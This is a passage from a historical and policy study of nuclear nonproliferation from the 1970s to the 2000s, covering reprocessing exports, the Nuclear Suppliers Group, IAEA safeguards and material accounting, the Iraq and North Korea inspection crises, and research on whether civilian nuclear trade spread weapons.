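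The American terms were little stronger. Schneider (1974) reported in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and the use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 the United States told India that it would not count nuclear explosives as peaceful, whatever they were for, but India disagreed.

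India's legal position was stronger than its technical one. A device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, which is why the NPT forbids its non-weapon members to make nuclear explosives of any kind. But India had not signed the treaty, and the 1956 promise did not mention explosives. The United States and the Soviet Union had also spent years testing nuclear explosions for excavation, and the NPT offered its members the benefits of such explosions. The weak point in India's case is that it kept using the heavy water after its supplier warned it in 1970 what the promise meant. Schneider also checked whether Indian ministers had lied about their plans. They had said only that studies were under way, and he reported in the cable that there had been "no dissimulation". A month after the test Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister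 that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

### Why the terms were getting looser

The test came at a bad time for tightening controls on nuclear exports. The oil price shock of 1973 had made nuclear power attractive to many more countries, and the United States was losing its hold on the market. According to Sarkar (2019), *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 per cent between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, and West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich other countries' uranium. It did so for commercial reasons, but customers concluded that American fuel was no longer dependable. Suppliers that would sell the means of making fuel along with the plants now had an advantage over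 American companies, which did not offer it.

Brazil had bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse. It also wanted enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States repeatedly refused to sell. On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply eight power reactors over 15 years, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The order, worth about 12 billion marks, was the largest single export in German history. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, argues that the motives were mostly domestic. Helmut Schmidt had become chancellor after a spy scandal and needed to create jobs, and his government expected more than 100,000 from the deal. The reactor industry faced mass protests at home and had few markets open to it abroad.

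Brazil's first choice for enrichment was the gas centrifuge, but the technology belonged to Urenco, a commercial consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the British and Dutch vetoed the sale. West Germany offered its own jet nozzle process instead. It forces uranium hexafluoride, mixed with a light gas, round a tight curve at high speed, so that the heavier molecules collect towards the outside. The process used a great deal of electricity, and nobody had operated it commercially. Peter Hermes, the chief West German negotiator, argued that such an inefficient process would be hard to misuse. Bandarra points out that South Africa, which had acquired the same technology, later adapted it to make bombs.

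American officials asked why Brazil needed to separate plutonium. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, told the West German ambassador that the United States had more than fifty reactors and not one working reprocessing plant, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Kissinger did not press the point, because he feared France would take the contract. Brazil, which was outside the NPT, accepted IAEA safeguards on the deal in February 1976. President Carter, who took office the next year, thought the safeguards were not enough, because Brazil could copy the German plants and run the copies without inspectors. Schmidt refused to cancel the deal. In June 1977 West Germany announced it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but exempted the Brazilian contract.

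Cost and delay eventually curtailed the German-Brazilian deal after American pressure had failed to. DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025) quotes a Green member of the German parliament as saying that one reactor was connected to the grid in 2000 after 24 years of construction, one is still unfinished, and six never got past the planning stage. The jet nozzle never became a commercial technology. But Brazil also ran a separate, secret military programme, which became public in the 1980s, so Carter's suspicion of the government's motives was reasonable even if that programme did not rely on the German plants.

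### France's two reprocessing plants

South Korea gave in much sooner. President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops. By late 1974 American officials knew he was negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant. Burr (2017) follows the argument through declassified cables in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Korean officials said the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. The American ambassador replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). When the Korean ambassador in Washington said the plant was too small for weapons, Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, answered that in a year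 of uninterrupted work it could separate enough plutonium for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, a point the ambassador conceded was "devastating".

South Korea had ratified the NPT in April 1975, and IAEA safeguards would have covered the plant. White House staff did not think this was enough. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned that such undertakings could count as mere "paper assurances". So the United States threatened to withdraw $249 million in credits for a power reactor, and Canada said it could not sell South Korea reactors unless it cancelled the French deal. The French government did not object to cancellation as long as somebody compensated the manufacturer. Park dropped the plant in January 1976, after bargaining over what he would get in return. He suspended the weapons programme that December, although the CIA later found that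 some work had continued, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

Pakistan had signed for a larger French plant, at Chashma, in late 1974. When Kissinger asked the French foreign minister in 1976 to delay the sale, the minister replied that it was consistent with the principles that the exporters had just agreed in London. He was right, because those principles did not apply to existing contracts. Jacques Chirac, the prime minister, publicly rejected American interference. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried than Chirac about the spread of weapons, but he wanted Pakistan to cancel the contract so that the French government would not owe its industry compensation and his Gaullist opponents could not accuse him of giving in to Washington.

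The United States also made concessions to France in return for its co-operation, including one on another dual-use technology. In May 1976 Kissinger advised President Ford to let an American company, Control Data, sell France an advanced computer for its nuclear weapons programme, an export that American policy normally forbade. He wrote that this could make France more helpful over reprocessing plants. Chirac resigned that August, and in December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. It cancelled the Pakistani contract in 1978 but refused to say so in public. The National Security Archive (2011), quoting an arms control website, describes the plant the French left behind as an "empty shell".

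Sarkar attributes the difference between France and West Germany to what the United States could offer each. France wanted American computers, licences and military help, and its government controlled its nuclear industry. West Germany wanted mainly to export, and several ministries and companies had a say. The buyers also differed in what they stood to lose. South Korea depended on American soldiers and credit, while Brazil could treat American objections as an insult to its sovereignty.

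### Khan and the centrifuge

While governments argued over plutonium plants, Pakistan was acquiring the means to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in Amsterdam since 1972 for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent some time at Urenco's plant at Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copies of the designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan obtained the designs without any inspection, although Urenco's British and Dutch partners had refused to let Brazil buy centrifuges under inspection.

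Pakistan still had to buy components. The designs were more useful for this than a finished plant would have been, because the parts were ordinary industrial goods. One was the inverter, which supplies current at the exact frequency a centrifuge motor needs. In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan had been buying inverters from the British branch of an American company, Emerson Electric. Britain banned the export and asked other governments to do the same, but too late to stop one shipment. The CIA warned the following month that Pakistan might succeed in getting the main parts it lacked.

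The National Security Archive counts about 300 American protests to other governments over the next three years. A West German diplomat replied to one of the first that his country's controls were "more than adequate", though Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. American officials could no longer prevent Pakistan's programme by refusing to sell a plant, but they hoped at least to slow it down and make it more expensive, which was a realistic aim.

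### The suppliers' club

Exporters that belonged to the NPT already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose sale required IAEA safeguards. But the list covered equipment and materials, not the technology behind them, and France, which had refused to sign the treaty, was not a member of the committee. Other exporters were reluctant to give up sales that France might then make.

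Kissinger therefore proposed a smaller group. He told his staff that he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and that other countries, which had more to fear from new nuclear powers, should share the work. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, met in London in April 1975. Its seven members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), France had joined on the conditions that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential.

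The suppliers' hardest dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear programme inspectors should see. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a country that bought even one reactor to open all its nuclear plants to the IAEA. France said this amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had rejected it, and would accept safeguards only on what a supplier had sold and the material produced in it. Kissinger did not want to lose France, and Canada gave way. The gap in the IAEA's first rules therefore remained for buyers outside the treaty.

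The guidelines that the seven suppliers agreed on in November 1975 set conditions for each sale. The buyer had to promise to make no nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones, to guard the material against theft, and to accept safeguards on anything from the trigger list. The list now included the know-how for reprocessing and for centrifuges. On sales of the sensitive plants themselves, the suppliers promised only "restraint" and consultation. Each government applied the rules through its own laws, with no penalty for ignoring them. George Vest, the American official who ran the negotiations, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

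The guidelines also did not cover ordinary industrial equipment. In July 1975 West Germany approved a sale by Borsig, a Berlin company, of compressors for an Indian heavy-water plant, after Canada and the United States had refused to license the same type. The compressors had many other uses, such as pumping gas through pipelines. Under American pressure the West German government held up the sale, and in January 1977 it added such compressors to its national control list, defining them partly by their technical properties and partly by the buyer's intended use. The group as a whole, divided over full-scope safeguards, stopped meeting in 1978 and agreed to tougher controls only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme.

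### Plutonium at home and contracts abroad

American energy planners had long expected electricity companies to recycle plutonium as fuel, and then to adopt breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. In October 1976 Ford said that the United States should no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable, and asked all suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. Carter went further in April 1977. He deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, withheld federal support from a nearly complete plant at Barnwell in South Carolina, and cut back the breeder programme.

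The reasoning was that the United States could hardly call a Brazilian or Pakistani reprocessing plant suspicious while building its own for ordinary commercial use, and that giving up plutonium would set an example. But giving it up was easier for the United States than it would have been for others, because Americans had plenty of uranium and coal. Britain, France and Japan had invested heavily in reprocessing and carried on with it.

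Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period, the Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Buyers also needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin or transfer it to someone else, even if another country had supplied the reactor. Most controversially, the Act required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to include the new conditions, and a customer that refused could lose its supply of American fuel.

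The United States had a contract to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but India would not accept inspectors at its other plants. Carter made exceptions and let shipments through, and West German officials, whose sales to India he was trying to restrict, saw a double standard. The European Community also objected to reopening its agreement with the United States, and successive presidents exempted it each year until the two sides concluded a new one in the 1990s. The Act worked best on countries that needed American fuel and had less political weight than India or the Community.

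Carter also tried to persuade other countries by launching the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation in October 1977. More than 40 countries, buyers as well as suppliers, sent experts to compare ways of making, using and disposing of nuclear fuel and to judge which made weapons hardest to build. His officials hoped the evaluation would show that the world could do without plutonium. But by the time it ended in February 1980, the experts had found no fuel cycle that technology alone could make safe from misuse. They treated proliferation as mainly a political problem, to be managed with better safeguards and international arrangements. Their conclusion was sensible, but it gave Carter little support for treating reprocessing as a special danger, and countries that wanted to reprocess could cite it.

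### Discrimination and broken promises

Buyers saw this as a breach of the bargain of 1968, because sellers meeting in private were withdrawing part of what the treaty had offered them. Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia were among the countries that said the London group violated Article IV of the NPT. In April 1977, at a conference in Iran, delegates from developing countries and the nuclear industry protested against Carter's policy in what became known as the Persepolis declaration. A Brazilian member of parliament said that his country and West Germany were "not two colonies" of the United States. The suppliers published their guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978, partly to answer the charge that they were running a secret cartel.

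The suppliers' best reply was that inspections might not give enough warning. Inspectors watching a power reactor can expect months of notice if its owner tries to turn the fuel into a bomb. But a government that already holds separated plutonium may need only weeks, so even an accurate report could arrive too late to be useful. American officials added that a country with a handful of reactors had no economic reason to reprocess its spent fuel, and they favoured multinational plants that would serve several countries.

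This was a strong argument against selling the plants, but it did not answer the complaint. The United States was asking customers to rely on foreign fuel only a few years after it had stopped taking new orders. Kissinger himself doubted that even a jointly run plant would be safe, because the host government could expel its partners. The rules were also unequal. In another memorandum, Lodal and Elliott acknowledged that the suppliers' controls would be "considerably less stringent" than those the United States was imposing on South Korea. South Korea had joined the NPT and lost its reprocessing plant, while Brazil, which had not joined, kept its contract for one. India had exploded a device and was still receiving American fuel. Each decision had security reasons behind it, but a government looking at the results would not have concluded that signing the treaty brought better access to technology.

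### Osirak

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1970s France sold it a research reactor, Osirak, for peaceful purposes only and under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's main enemies, Iran and Israel, did not trust the arrangement. Iranian aircraft attacked the site in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded Iran, and did minor damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, as saying that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". Many governments condemned the raid, and many analysts thought it reflected distrust of safeguards as well as of Iraq.

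Those who think the strike slowed Iraq down point out that it destroyed the most important part of the programme. France did not rebuild the reactor, and Iraq never obtained another that could make plutonium in quantity. If Osirak had run through the 1980s, Iraq might have gained enough material and experience to build a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel's defenders add that a state can expel inspectors whenever it chooses.

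The opposing view is that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb and that the attack pushed Iraq towards a better one. To make plutonium in any quantity, Iraqi engineers would have had to surround the core with natural uranium while French technicians and visiting inspectors could see what they were doing. The reactor's fuel was weapons-grade uranium, but France had delivered less than one significant quantity of it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money into a secret enrichment effort, and its staff grew from a few hundred people to several thousand.

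The expansion is good evidence that the strike strengthened Iraq's determination, but Iraq might have pursued weapons anyway. Its scientists were already looking into the weapons option, and the war with Iran gave their government another reason to want it. The raid probably delayed the plutonium route by years while speeding up the programme as a whole. It also made the programme harder to monitor, because Osirak had been a single, well-known building and its replacements were at undeclared sites. Iraq stayed in the NPT, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting the sites it did declare.

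## What nuclear inspectors could and could not see, 1970 to 2003

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's research reactors twice a year and correctly found that all the declared uranium was in place. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at the same research centre. Nobody had asked the inspectors to look for undeclared plants, and they could not have determined the government's intentions from measurements of uranium. Whether a country's declared material is all there, whether it has undeclared plants and what its government intends are separate questions, and many of the quarrels over inspection between 1970 and 2003 came from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

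### Declarations, seals and cameras

The NPT left the details of safeguards to the IAEA, and a committee of member states worked them out in Vienna in 1970 and 1971. The resulting model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

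The government first sets up a national accounting system, sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and describes the design of each plant. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", zones in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators keep the books for each zone and stop from time to time to take inventory. Inspectors compare the books with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to a laboratory.

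Inspectors do not recheck everything on every visit. They seal containers and leave cameras running between visits, along with the movement, radiation and power monitors that the IAEA lists among its surveillance devices. If a seal is unbroken and the camera shows nobody near the store, they treat the last count as still valid.

Inspectors come more often when a government could use the material in a bomb more quickly. The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for material in irradiated fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

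Full safeguards do not cover all nuclear material. They begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so inspectors do not check mines. Uranium exporters had asked for this exemption, whereas the American consultants of 1946 had wanted to treat any national mine as a violation. A government may also withdraw material for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, chiefly submarine reactors, if it first agrees on the arrangements with the IAEA. Canada would have been the first country to use this loophole when it planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987, but it dropped the plan two years later.

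### Material unaccounted for

When staff take stock, the amount they find never quite matches the books. The difference is called "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A reprocessing plant might start the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 2,000 kg in spent fuel and ship out 1,950 kg. It should then have 150 kg left. If staff measure only 144 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, lost in the waste or taken by somebody, or the spent fuel may have held less plutonium than the operators estimated.

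Suppose the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the receipts, or 10 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the accounts will usually show anything from 20 kg missing to 20 kg too much. If the IAEA wants no more than one false alarm in twenty years without a diversion, it must set the alarm at about 16 kg. An operator who removed 8 kg, one significant quantity, would set it off only about one time in five. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 33 kg, enough for four bombs by the IAEA's reckoning.

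A bigger plant makes this worse, because the same percentage error means more plutonium. In 1967 the IAEA tested its methods at West Valley, a reprocessing plant in New York State, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for, which was a good result. But at a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent is 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

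The problem arises only at plants that process material in bulk, as liquid, gas or powder. Fuel at a power reactor comes in assemblies, which inspectors can count.

### What West Germany feared inspectors would learn

Industrial countries did not want inspectors moving freely through their plants, and the draft treaty caused an uproar in West Germany. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence report, wrote that members of parliament and scientists feared IAEA inspectors from communist countries would spy on West German nuclear technology. Werner Marx, a Christian Democrat defence expert, worried that the Soviet Union could obstruct civilian research by claiming that it was secret weapons work. American officials replied that a country could reject any individual inspector and that the procedures left no room for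 espionage.

Hughes did not think these objections were the central issue. West German politicians resented the prospect of ranking permanently below Britain and France, and suspected that Washington had secretly made a deal with Moscow. Some seemed unwilling to rule out a West German bomb for ever, though none proposed to build one. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat as saying that not one of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported the treaty. Willy Brandt's new government signed it in November 1969, but ratification would depend on safeguards talks between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, according to the US Embassy in Bonn (1969).

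Still, the worry about espionage was more than a pretext. West German negotiators kept pressing for limits on inspectors' access after their government had signed. Japan, which had no stake in the disputes over rank within NATO, asked for similar limits.

The model agreement adopted a method of tracking the flow of material with instruments at a few "strategic points" instead of relying on roving inspectors. Scientists at West Germany's Karlsruhe nuclear research centre had done much of the work on this method. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points that the government and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand. They must protect commercial secrets, and may have to study sensitive design drawings on the premises. In *Safeguards*, Ungerer (1971), then West Germany's representative in Vienna, welcomed these rules as guarantees against undue interference.

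The agreement also caps inspection days, at one-sixth of a person-year for a reactor. For plants handling plutonium, the cap rises with the square root of the amount of material. A plant with four times the plutonium can therefore get only twice the inspection days, although its measurement error may be four times as large.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted stricter rules, and they prevailed on one important point. The final text lets inspectors make their own measurements, whereas Japan had first proposed that the IAEA check only that each government was running a control system. The Euratom countries then tried and failed to limit the IAEA's role on their territory to spot checks on Euratom's inspectors. They did get special arrangements, which Japan insisted on sharing. IAEA negotiators said that the reasons for these arrangements were purely technical. Fischer calls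 this "a convenient fiction", since West Germany and Japan would not have ratified without them.

Vaynman and Volpe explain that states could accept so much inspection because nuclear technology is niche, so an inspector at a fuel plant learns little about a country's aircraft or tanks. The West German case fits this explanation well. Its industry feared for its trade secrets, which confidentiality rules and agreed access points could reasonably protect. But these measures also meant that inspectors had no routine right to look into the building next door.

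### Iraq's undeclared plants

The Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad had more than 80 buildings besides the reactors, fuel stores and pilot fuel plant that inspectors visited. A high earth bank hid much of the site. Iraq had not listed the other buildings as holding nuclear material, so inspectors could not enter them on routine visits. The model agreement allows "special inspections" at other places, but the IAEA had never asked for one at an undeclared location. It also did not know where to look, because governments did not share their satellite pictures for fear of revealing how much they could see.

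Iraq's defeat in Kuwait changed this. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and the IAEA soon had the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. Iraq's supposedly complete declaration that month did not mention enrichment. A defecting scientist said that Iraq was separating uranium with electromagnets, which bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ones curve more sharply. His claim sounded incredible because the United States had used the method during the Second World War and dropped it as inefficient. In June, Iraqi officials turned inspectors away from a site, but the team saw workers loading the equipment onto lorries. In September another team spent four days stuck in a car park because it would not hand back documents it had found. By the end of October, inspectors had uncovered three secret enrichment programmes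 and an effort to design a Nagasaki-type bomb.

How close Iraq had come to a bomb is less certain. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough fissile material for a bomb in 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers, who studied the captured documents in April 1992, reportedly concluded that a crude weapon was at least three years away. The longer estimate looks sounder because Ekeus counted only the time needed to make the material and left little room for delays at unfinished plants.

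Inspectors found all the weapons-usable material that Iraq had declared, untouched. For many people this made the failure worse, since the IAEA had been checking the wrong buildings. But Fischer argues that the checks on declared material were also weak. The IAEA based the number of visits on the amount of material at each reactor. Neither of Iraq's two stocks of highly enriched fuel reached a significant quantity, so two visits a year seemed enough, even though the combined stocks could have made one bomb. In 1995 Iraq admitted that during the war it had planned to make one by seizing both stocks straight after an inspection, when the next visit would have been six months away.

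### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. Its initial report listed a small reactor the country had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was in fact a reprocessing plant. Officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said they had separated it from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

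The IAEA could check North Korea's account of its reprocessing in the laboratory. Reprocessing removes americium from plutonium, and one plutonium isotope then decays into more americium at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. The analyses pointed to several operations, not the one North Korea had declared. The waste North Korea handed over did not match the plutonium either. Inspectors knew the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

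Inspecting more waste might have settled the question. American satellite pictures showed two buildings that looked like waste stores and were missing from North Korea's initial report. Somebody had tried to disguise them with trees. North Korea said they were military sites and refused entry. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, demanded a special inspection, and the IAEA's board backed him on 25 February 1993. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May only "invited" it to comply.

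North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it took effect. A year later its operators mixed up the small reactor's fuel as they unloaded it, so inspectors could no longer reconstruct how long each part had been inside. That record would have given them another way to work out the missing plutonium. The United States proposed sanctions, North Korea said that sanctions meant war, and former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to ease the crisis. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about four billion dollars. Inspectors would get into the suspected waste stores only when much of the work on the new reactors was complete, at least five years later.

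Critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing what the NPT already forbade. The American government had decided to accept uncertainty about the old plutonium as long as North Korea made no more, which was defensible when the alternative might have been a war. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

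Chemical analysis, satellite pictures and a few visits exposed a false declaration within months. The IAEA had less success using its right to a special inspection, because the model agreement requires the consent of the government concerned. If that government refuses, the board can insist, and then can only report the refusal to the Security Council.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Blix told the IAEA's board in 1991 that inspectors could find secret plants if they had intelligence about where to look, a right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support. The IAEA could make some changes under its existing powers, such as wider use of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for particles of uranium or plutonium. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol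 to the safeguards agreements.

Under the protocol, a government reports on much more than its nuclear material, including factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, not just the strategic points in a plant, usually with a day's notice and sometimes with two hours'. They may also visit related factories that hold no nuclear material, and take samples elsewhere to resolve doubts. Governments can "manage" this access, for example by covering equipment that would reveal trade secrets.

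Some European Union countries raised the old objections again during the negotiations. They said that the measures put commercial information at risk, and that searching buildings with no nuclear material might even be unconstitutional. They also argued that only the more responsible states would accept the new duties. That last objection was a good one, because each government decides for itself whether to add the protocol. The NPT requires a safeguards agreement, but the model agreement allows amendments only if both sides consent, so the IAEA could not rewrite existing agreements on its own. About 140 states have added the protocol.

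Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure where the protocol was in force, whereas inspectors under the older agreements repeatedly missed undeclared plants. The comparison somewhat overstates the protocol's effectiveness, because a government with a secret plant has good reason not to sign. A refusal is still useful because it attracts attention.

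### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. While they were away, the American government came to believe that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Its main evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and had reportedly sought uranium in Niger. The Security Council sent the inspectors back in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere.

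On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had made 218 visits to 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The tubes fitted Iraq's account that it wanted them for artillery rockets, and the documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 16 March, four days before the invasion began, the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing.

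Cheney's argument from the inspectors' record was weak. Before 1991 they had seen only what Iraq declared. In 2003 they could go anywhere in the country, and they could build on seven years of work in the 1990s, when the IAEA reconstructed the old programme from captured papers and destroyed its equipment. An electromagnetic or centrifuge plant large enough to matter would have needed buildings, power, imported parts and many staff. Inspectors could still miss small things. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge project, had kept drawings and a few components buried in his garden since 1991. These could have helped a future programme but did not amount to an active one. Nobody found them until he handed them over after the invasion.

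After the war the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led search team, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. The inspectors had been right about what Iraq was doing, and those who distrusted his intentions were probably right too. The American government mistakenly took his intentions, along with some bad intelligence, as evidence that the plants existed. Inspectors can find evidence of intentions, such as bomb designs or purchases with no civilian explanation, but a government can change its intentions without moving any nuclear material.

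### Whether the warning comes in time

Some critics think the IAEA is weak even at its original job of checking declared material. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, argued that it could not meet its own detection goals at large reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants, for the reason shown in the 33 kg example. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited his argument about fifteen years later and noted that the goals had not changed, though the IAEA no longer applied them everywhere. Miller thought it fair to judge safeguards by those goals, partly because lax accounting would also make theft by insiders easier.

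Inspections could also come too late. The IAEA's rule, quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, is that detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. That takes three weeks at most for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the detection goal is a month. A government that had prepared everything else in secret could finish a bomb before the inspectors' next visit. At an enrichment plant, it could also feed its declared stock of low-enriched uranium back into the centrifuges or move it to a secret plant, with most of the enrichment work already done. Other governments then need time to respond. In North Korea's case, just over a year passed between the false declaration and the Security Council's mild invitation to comply.

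Defenders reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of safeguards. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who took part in the negotiations of 1970, wrote in the same collection as Ungerer that the task was to "detect and thereby deter", not to catch a diverter in the act. A government considering taking 8 kg a year cannot be sure of escaping detection year after year, and it would have to deceive the cameras, seals and sampling as well as the accounts. The IAEA can station inspectors permanently at the most sensitive plants, and it can make some visits unannounced. Enrichment plants are easier to check than reprocessing plants in one respect, since most of their uranium is in cylinders that inspectors can weigh.

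This reply works well for slow theft from a plant whose owner wants to stay in the treaty and keep its trade, but it helps little against a government that has decided to take everything at once and accept the consequences. Cameras and resident inspectors would probably reveal such a seizure within days rather than a month, but the time left to respond would depend on the stock of material and on the plant. More inspectors would not lengthen that time, though the government could do so by holding less enriched uranium or separated plutonium, or by running fewer centrifuges. The NPT does not limit any of these.

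## Whether peaceful nuclear trade spread weapons

Between 1950 and 2000 governments signed more than 2,000 agreements to share civilian nuclear technology. Few of the countries that received help ever tried to build a bomb. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) counts seventeen weapons programmes since the first power reactor went into service in 1954, seven of which succeeded. The help may still have made countries more likely to try. Political scientists have tested this statistically and disagree, largely because they have counted different kinds of help.

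Critics of the trade say that training and equipment lower the cost of a weapons programme, so a government is more likely to start one and to finish it. They also say that a reactor industry creates officials who may lobby for a bomb to enlarge their own budgets, which would affect only the decision to start. Their third claim is that a peaceful programme gives a government an excuse to buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which would mainly help it to finish. Researchers therefore study the pursuit of weapons separately from their acquisition. In the coding Miller uses, pursuit begins with a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology used only for weapons.

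### Counting agreements and sensitive help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used nuclear cooperation agreements as his measure of civilian assistance. He found that countries receiving this assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that suppliers regarded as innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

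Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) placed the danger in a much narrower set of transfers, which he called sensitive assistance. These were transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and he found that they made recipients more likely to acquire weapons. The finding is plausible because enrichment and reprocessing plants can make the material for a bomb. France helped Israel build a secret reactor and reprocessing plant from the late 1950s, and in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. China also exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Algeria, but Algeria has never built a weapon.

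In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received technical help from the IAEA with the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The result is awkward for the IAEA, whose job is also to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Still, its projects are small, and it seems likelier that governments already interested in weapons asked for the help than that the help made them interested.

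Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. The difference between his finding and Kroenig's matters to suppliers of nuclear technology. If Kroenig is right, they can train engineers and sell research reactors with little risk of spreading weapons as long as they withhold the sensitive plants, which is roughly the policy the London suppliers' group adopted in the 1970s. That policy addressed only part of the risk if Fuhrmann is right.

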